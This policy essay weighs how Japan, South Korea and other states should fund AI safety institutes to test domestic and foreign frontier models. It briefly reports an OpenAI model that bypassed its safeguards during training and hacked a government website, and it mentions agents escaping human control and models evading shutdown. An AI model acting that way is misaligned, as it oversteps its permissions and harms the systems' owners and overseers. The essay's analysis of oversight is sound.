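A government that pays for an AI model has a duty to know what the model can do. Japan has committed up to ¥1 trillion over five years to the domestic foundation model led by SoftBank, partly to rely less on American and Chinese AI (Chen, 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*). South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wants a frontier model 10 to 20 times the size of those in the current contest (HeadTopics, 2026, *배경훈 부총리, AI 데이터센터 투자 지연 경고*). Foreign institutes have little reason to prioritise testing these models.

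Larger models also cost more to test. If a model in today's contest has 500 billion parameters, one ten times larger would need about nine eight-processor servers to run a single copy, and the Korean AISI has five.

The state will also use these models. Japan has given 180,000 government employees access to GENAI, a set of generative AI tools, and its Cabinet Office wants to add AI agents and more models developed in Japan. A fault in one of these systems could therefore reach every ministry at once.

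Claude Mythos made the security side of the argument more urgent in 2026. The Japanese cabinet approved a revised AI plan on 14 July, only about six months after the first. Officials had powerful models such as Mythos in mind, according to Jiji Press. The Cabinet Office based the revision on the rise of AI agents, and it sorts their risks into three groups:

- Technical risks, such as a chain of malfunctions that causes a large-scale failure.
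- Social risks, such as unclear responsibility for an agent's decisions and the effect on jobs.
- National security risks, such as an agent that finds a weakness in a computer system, plans an attack, carries it out and revises it.

The Cabinet Office believes legal rules alone cannot handle these risks because the technology changes too quickly. It also wants controls built into the models, technical tests of those controls, and better management inside the organisations that use AI. J-AISI is central to the technical work. Under the plan, it would evaluate frontier models before they threaten national security, assess how good they are at hacking, and collect information on vulnerabilities and incidents. Ministries would then use the results to revise their rules.

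Events in the autumn supported this reasoning. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. On 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language many sites use, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. 박 had already linked the call for more safety money in South Korea to hacking and agents that escape human control.

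Japan's response to its own data breaches shows how quickly a government can find money for security. Infobae's *Japón lanzó un plan de emergencia con IA y equipos de élite* (2026) reports that on 26 October Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministries to check their systems for weaknesses faster, with J-AISI's help. Eleven days later the government took about ¥10 billion from its reserves, more than the ¥8.8 billion package that bears J-AISI's name. Police work on cyberattacks received ¥4.1 billion, the Digital Agency's security ¥3.8 billion, and AI checks of government systems about ¥2 billion, according to *Japan to Spend 10 B. Yen from Reserves for Cybersecurity* (2026). J-AISI may receive some of the ¥2 billion, but the government did not announce a share for it, and the work is cybersecurity rather than AI testing.

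The main reply to the argument from need is that a larger budget in Tokyo or Seoul cannot buy access to models developed in California. The most dangerous abilities appear first in foreign models, so agreements with developers and shared tests may protect people more than local spending does. Japan's government partly accepts this, and its June draft of the revised plan proposed closer cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

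The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is one attempt to share such information. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents it as a shared commitment to advanced AI that is safe and widely available. Seven companies joined, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. They promised to disclose known risks and provide ways of interrupting their models. Independent evaluations would cover misuse and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. France did not announce a timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

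At the Paris meeting, Takaichi called loss of control a security problem that crosses borders and offered J-AISI's knowledge for joint work on risk assessment. But Japan did not join the final document. ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reports that the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the government was still considering its response and did not want to commit to one approach. Japan will be able to read a public directory without having signed, but the sensitive results would matter most for its security.

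Access is also of little use without skilled staff, since an institute with no engineers might sign an agreement it could not use. Local spending and foreign access therefore complement each other up to a point.

Running Britain's cyber and biological tests on the Japanese and South Korean models would help settle the dispute. If the domestic models were far weaker than Mythos, the two institutes could safely concentrate on access to foreign models, but if the domestic models came close, relying on foreign testers would leave a gap in testing. A record of why developers refuse access would also help, since more staff would overcome only some refusals.

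### Relying on the British and American institutes

A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can do so in Singapore as well as in London, so testing it in both places may waste the time of scarce specialists. IDAIS called AI safety "a global public good", and one careful evaluation could in principle serve every country. None of the three governments has publicly argued for leaving the hard tests to others, though J-AISI's original plan to use its foreign partners' evaluations came closest.

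Britain has the money for this role. The government announced a further £120 million for the AI Security Institute in October 2026. At the exchange rate in The Straits Times, that is S$205 million, about four times the Digital Trust Centre's five-year grant. It is nearly three times Japan's ¥8.8 billion package, though the two may cover different periods. At the Paris meeting, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered to share the institute's expertise, and he wants AI to be a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

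The American institute is a weaker foundation. It had 34 people in September 2026, according to 이데일리, and IFP has requested $84 million for it, which implies that its present budget is too small for the work. Its focus has also moved towards competitiveness.

Britain's priorities have narrowed as well. The new money comes with £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and ministers justified the package by citing cyber, biological and other new threats. This focus suits a small country that wants protection from cyberattacks and weapons, but does little for a country concerned about a chatbot's advice in Malay or a care robot in a Japanese home.

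The international network's ten-language test found weak safeguards against jailbreaking in Japanese and Korean, which British testers working in English would probably have missed. The Cabinet Office wants Japan to develop and evaluate AI "based on Japan's culture and customs", which also calls for people who know them.

Some safety work cannot be done abroad, such as handling South Koreans' complaints about AI, which a British institute will not do. Kim Myung-joo, the head of the Korean AISI, argued in November 2026 that a state that has decided to become an AI society must give its citizens somewhere to take their new worries. He warned that people who never use AI can also become its victims (김 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*).

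Relying on foreign testers also fits poorly with the reasons for buying domestic models. Japan's July plan warns against depending too much on any one country or company. South Korea's sovereign AI programme aims for technological independence and control over the country's data, ZDNet Korea reported. A government that fears losing access to foreign models should also consider that it could lose access to foreign test results. Japan's Cabinet Office addresses this by combining autonomy with a division of roles among like-minded countries, and it plans to exchange views on evaluation with the British and American institutes.

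How much these governments should spend depends partly on how many faults local testers find that foreign ones miss. Japan, South Korea or Singapore could take a model that Britain has already tested and test it again in local languages, with local tools and laws in mind. If the second test found few new faults, a small institute that translates and passes on foreign results would be good value. For jailbreaking, the ten-language exercise suggests that local tests would find more, though its results are only indicative. Singapore led that exercise, which shows that countries can divide up testing without Britain coordinating it.

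### Safety as a help to industry

All three governments justify safety work partly as a way to get more people and companies to use AI. In its July 2026 plan, Japan's Cabinet Office calls "Trustworthy AI" the country's competitive edge. In October Takaichi told ministers that wide use of high-performance AI was essential to the government's growth strategy, according to *Japan to Compile Action Plan for Spreading AI Use* (2026). Singapore's digital ministry and Kim, in Seoul, have made similar arguments.

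The possible economic return is a strong argument for spending on AI safety. Japanese government councils expect faster adoption of AI to add 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth. On a GDP of ¥670 trillion, that is worth about ¥1.3 trillion in the first year. If safety work secured 1 per cent of that gain, it would be worth ¥13 billion, more than the ¥8.8 billion cost of the safety package. A finance ministry may also find it easier to support spending for this return than for protection against a disaster that has not happened.

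A ministry that wants AI to spread may prefer guidance to difficult tests, because a checklist helps a company launch its product, while a test that finds a dangerous ability may delay the launch. J-AISI's early guides fit this worry, as does the fact that ministries that promote AI fund or oversee the three institutes. The July plan fits it too. The plan projects public and private investment up to fiscal 2040 (apparently ¥23.1 trillion for AI in specific industries, ¥10.5 trillion for AI robots and ¥68 trillion for chips) but gives no amount for strengthening J-AISI.

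Britain is a counterexample. Its government also argued in October that the economic benefits of AI depend on protection from cyber and biological threats, and its institute runs some of the hardest tests in the world. The difference may be which customers a government has in mind. Hospitals and power companies want to know whether their systems can survive an attack, while shops with chatbots mostly want to avoid embarrassing answers.

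Private testers could meet much of the demand from ordinary companies. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, describes a South Korean firm, Selectstar, that designs evaluations and red-teaming exercises for the AI services its clients use. 정 writes that competition in AI is moving from how well a country builds models to how far people can trust them. If companies will pay for that trust, it is a weak reason for public spending. Public money would do more good on tests that no customer will pay for, such as whether a model can evade a shutdown or help with a weapon.

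Government purchasing could turn the argument from adoption into a case for harder tests. The Cabinet Office wants ministries to take the lead in buying AI safely and is drawing up rules for their use of AI agents. If those rules required products to pass J-AISI's tests before ministries could buy them, companies would have a commercial reason to submit to the tests.

Surveys could show whether fear of unsafe AI holds companies back from using it, or whether cost and a lack of skills matter more. Comparing firms that used J-AISI's testing tool with similar firms that did not would give better evidence, provided the two groups were equally keen on AI beforehand. To show whether this argument leads the institutes to favour guidance over tests that a product can fail, they would have to publish how much of their budgets goes to each.
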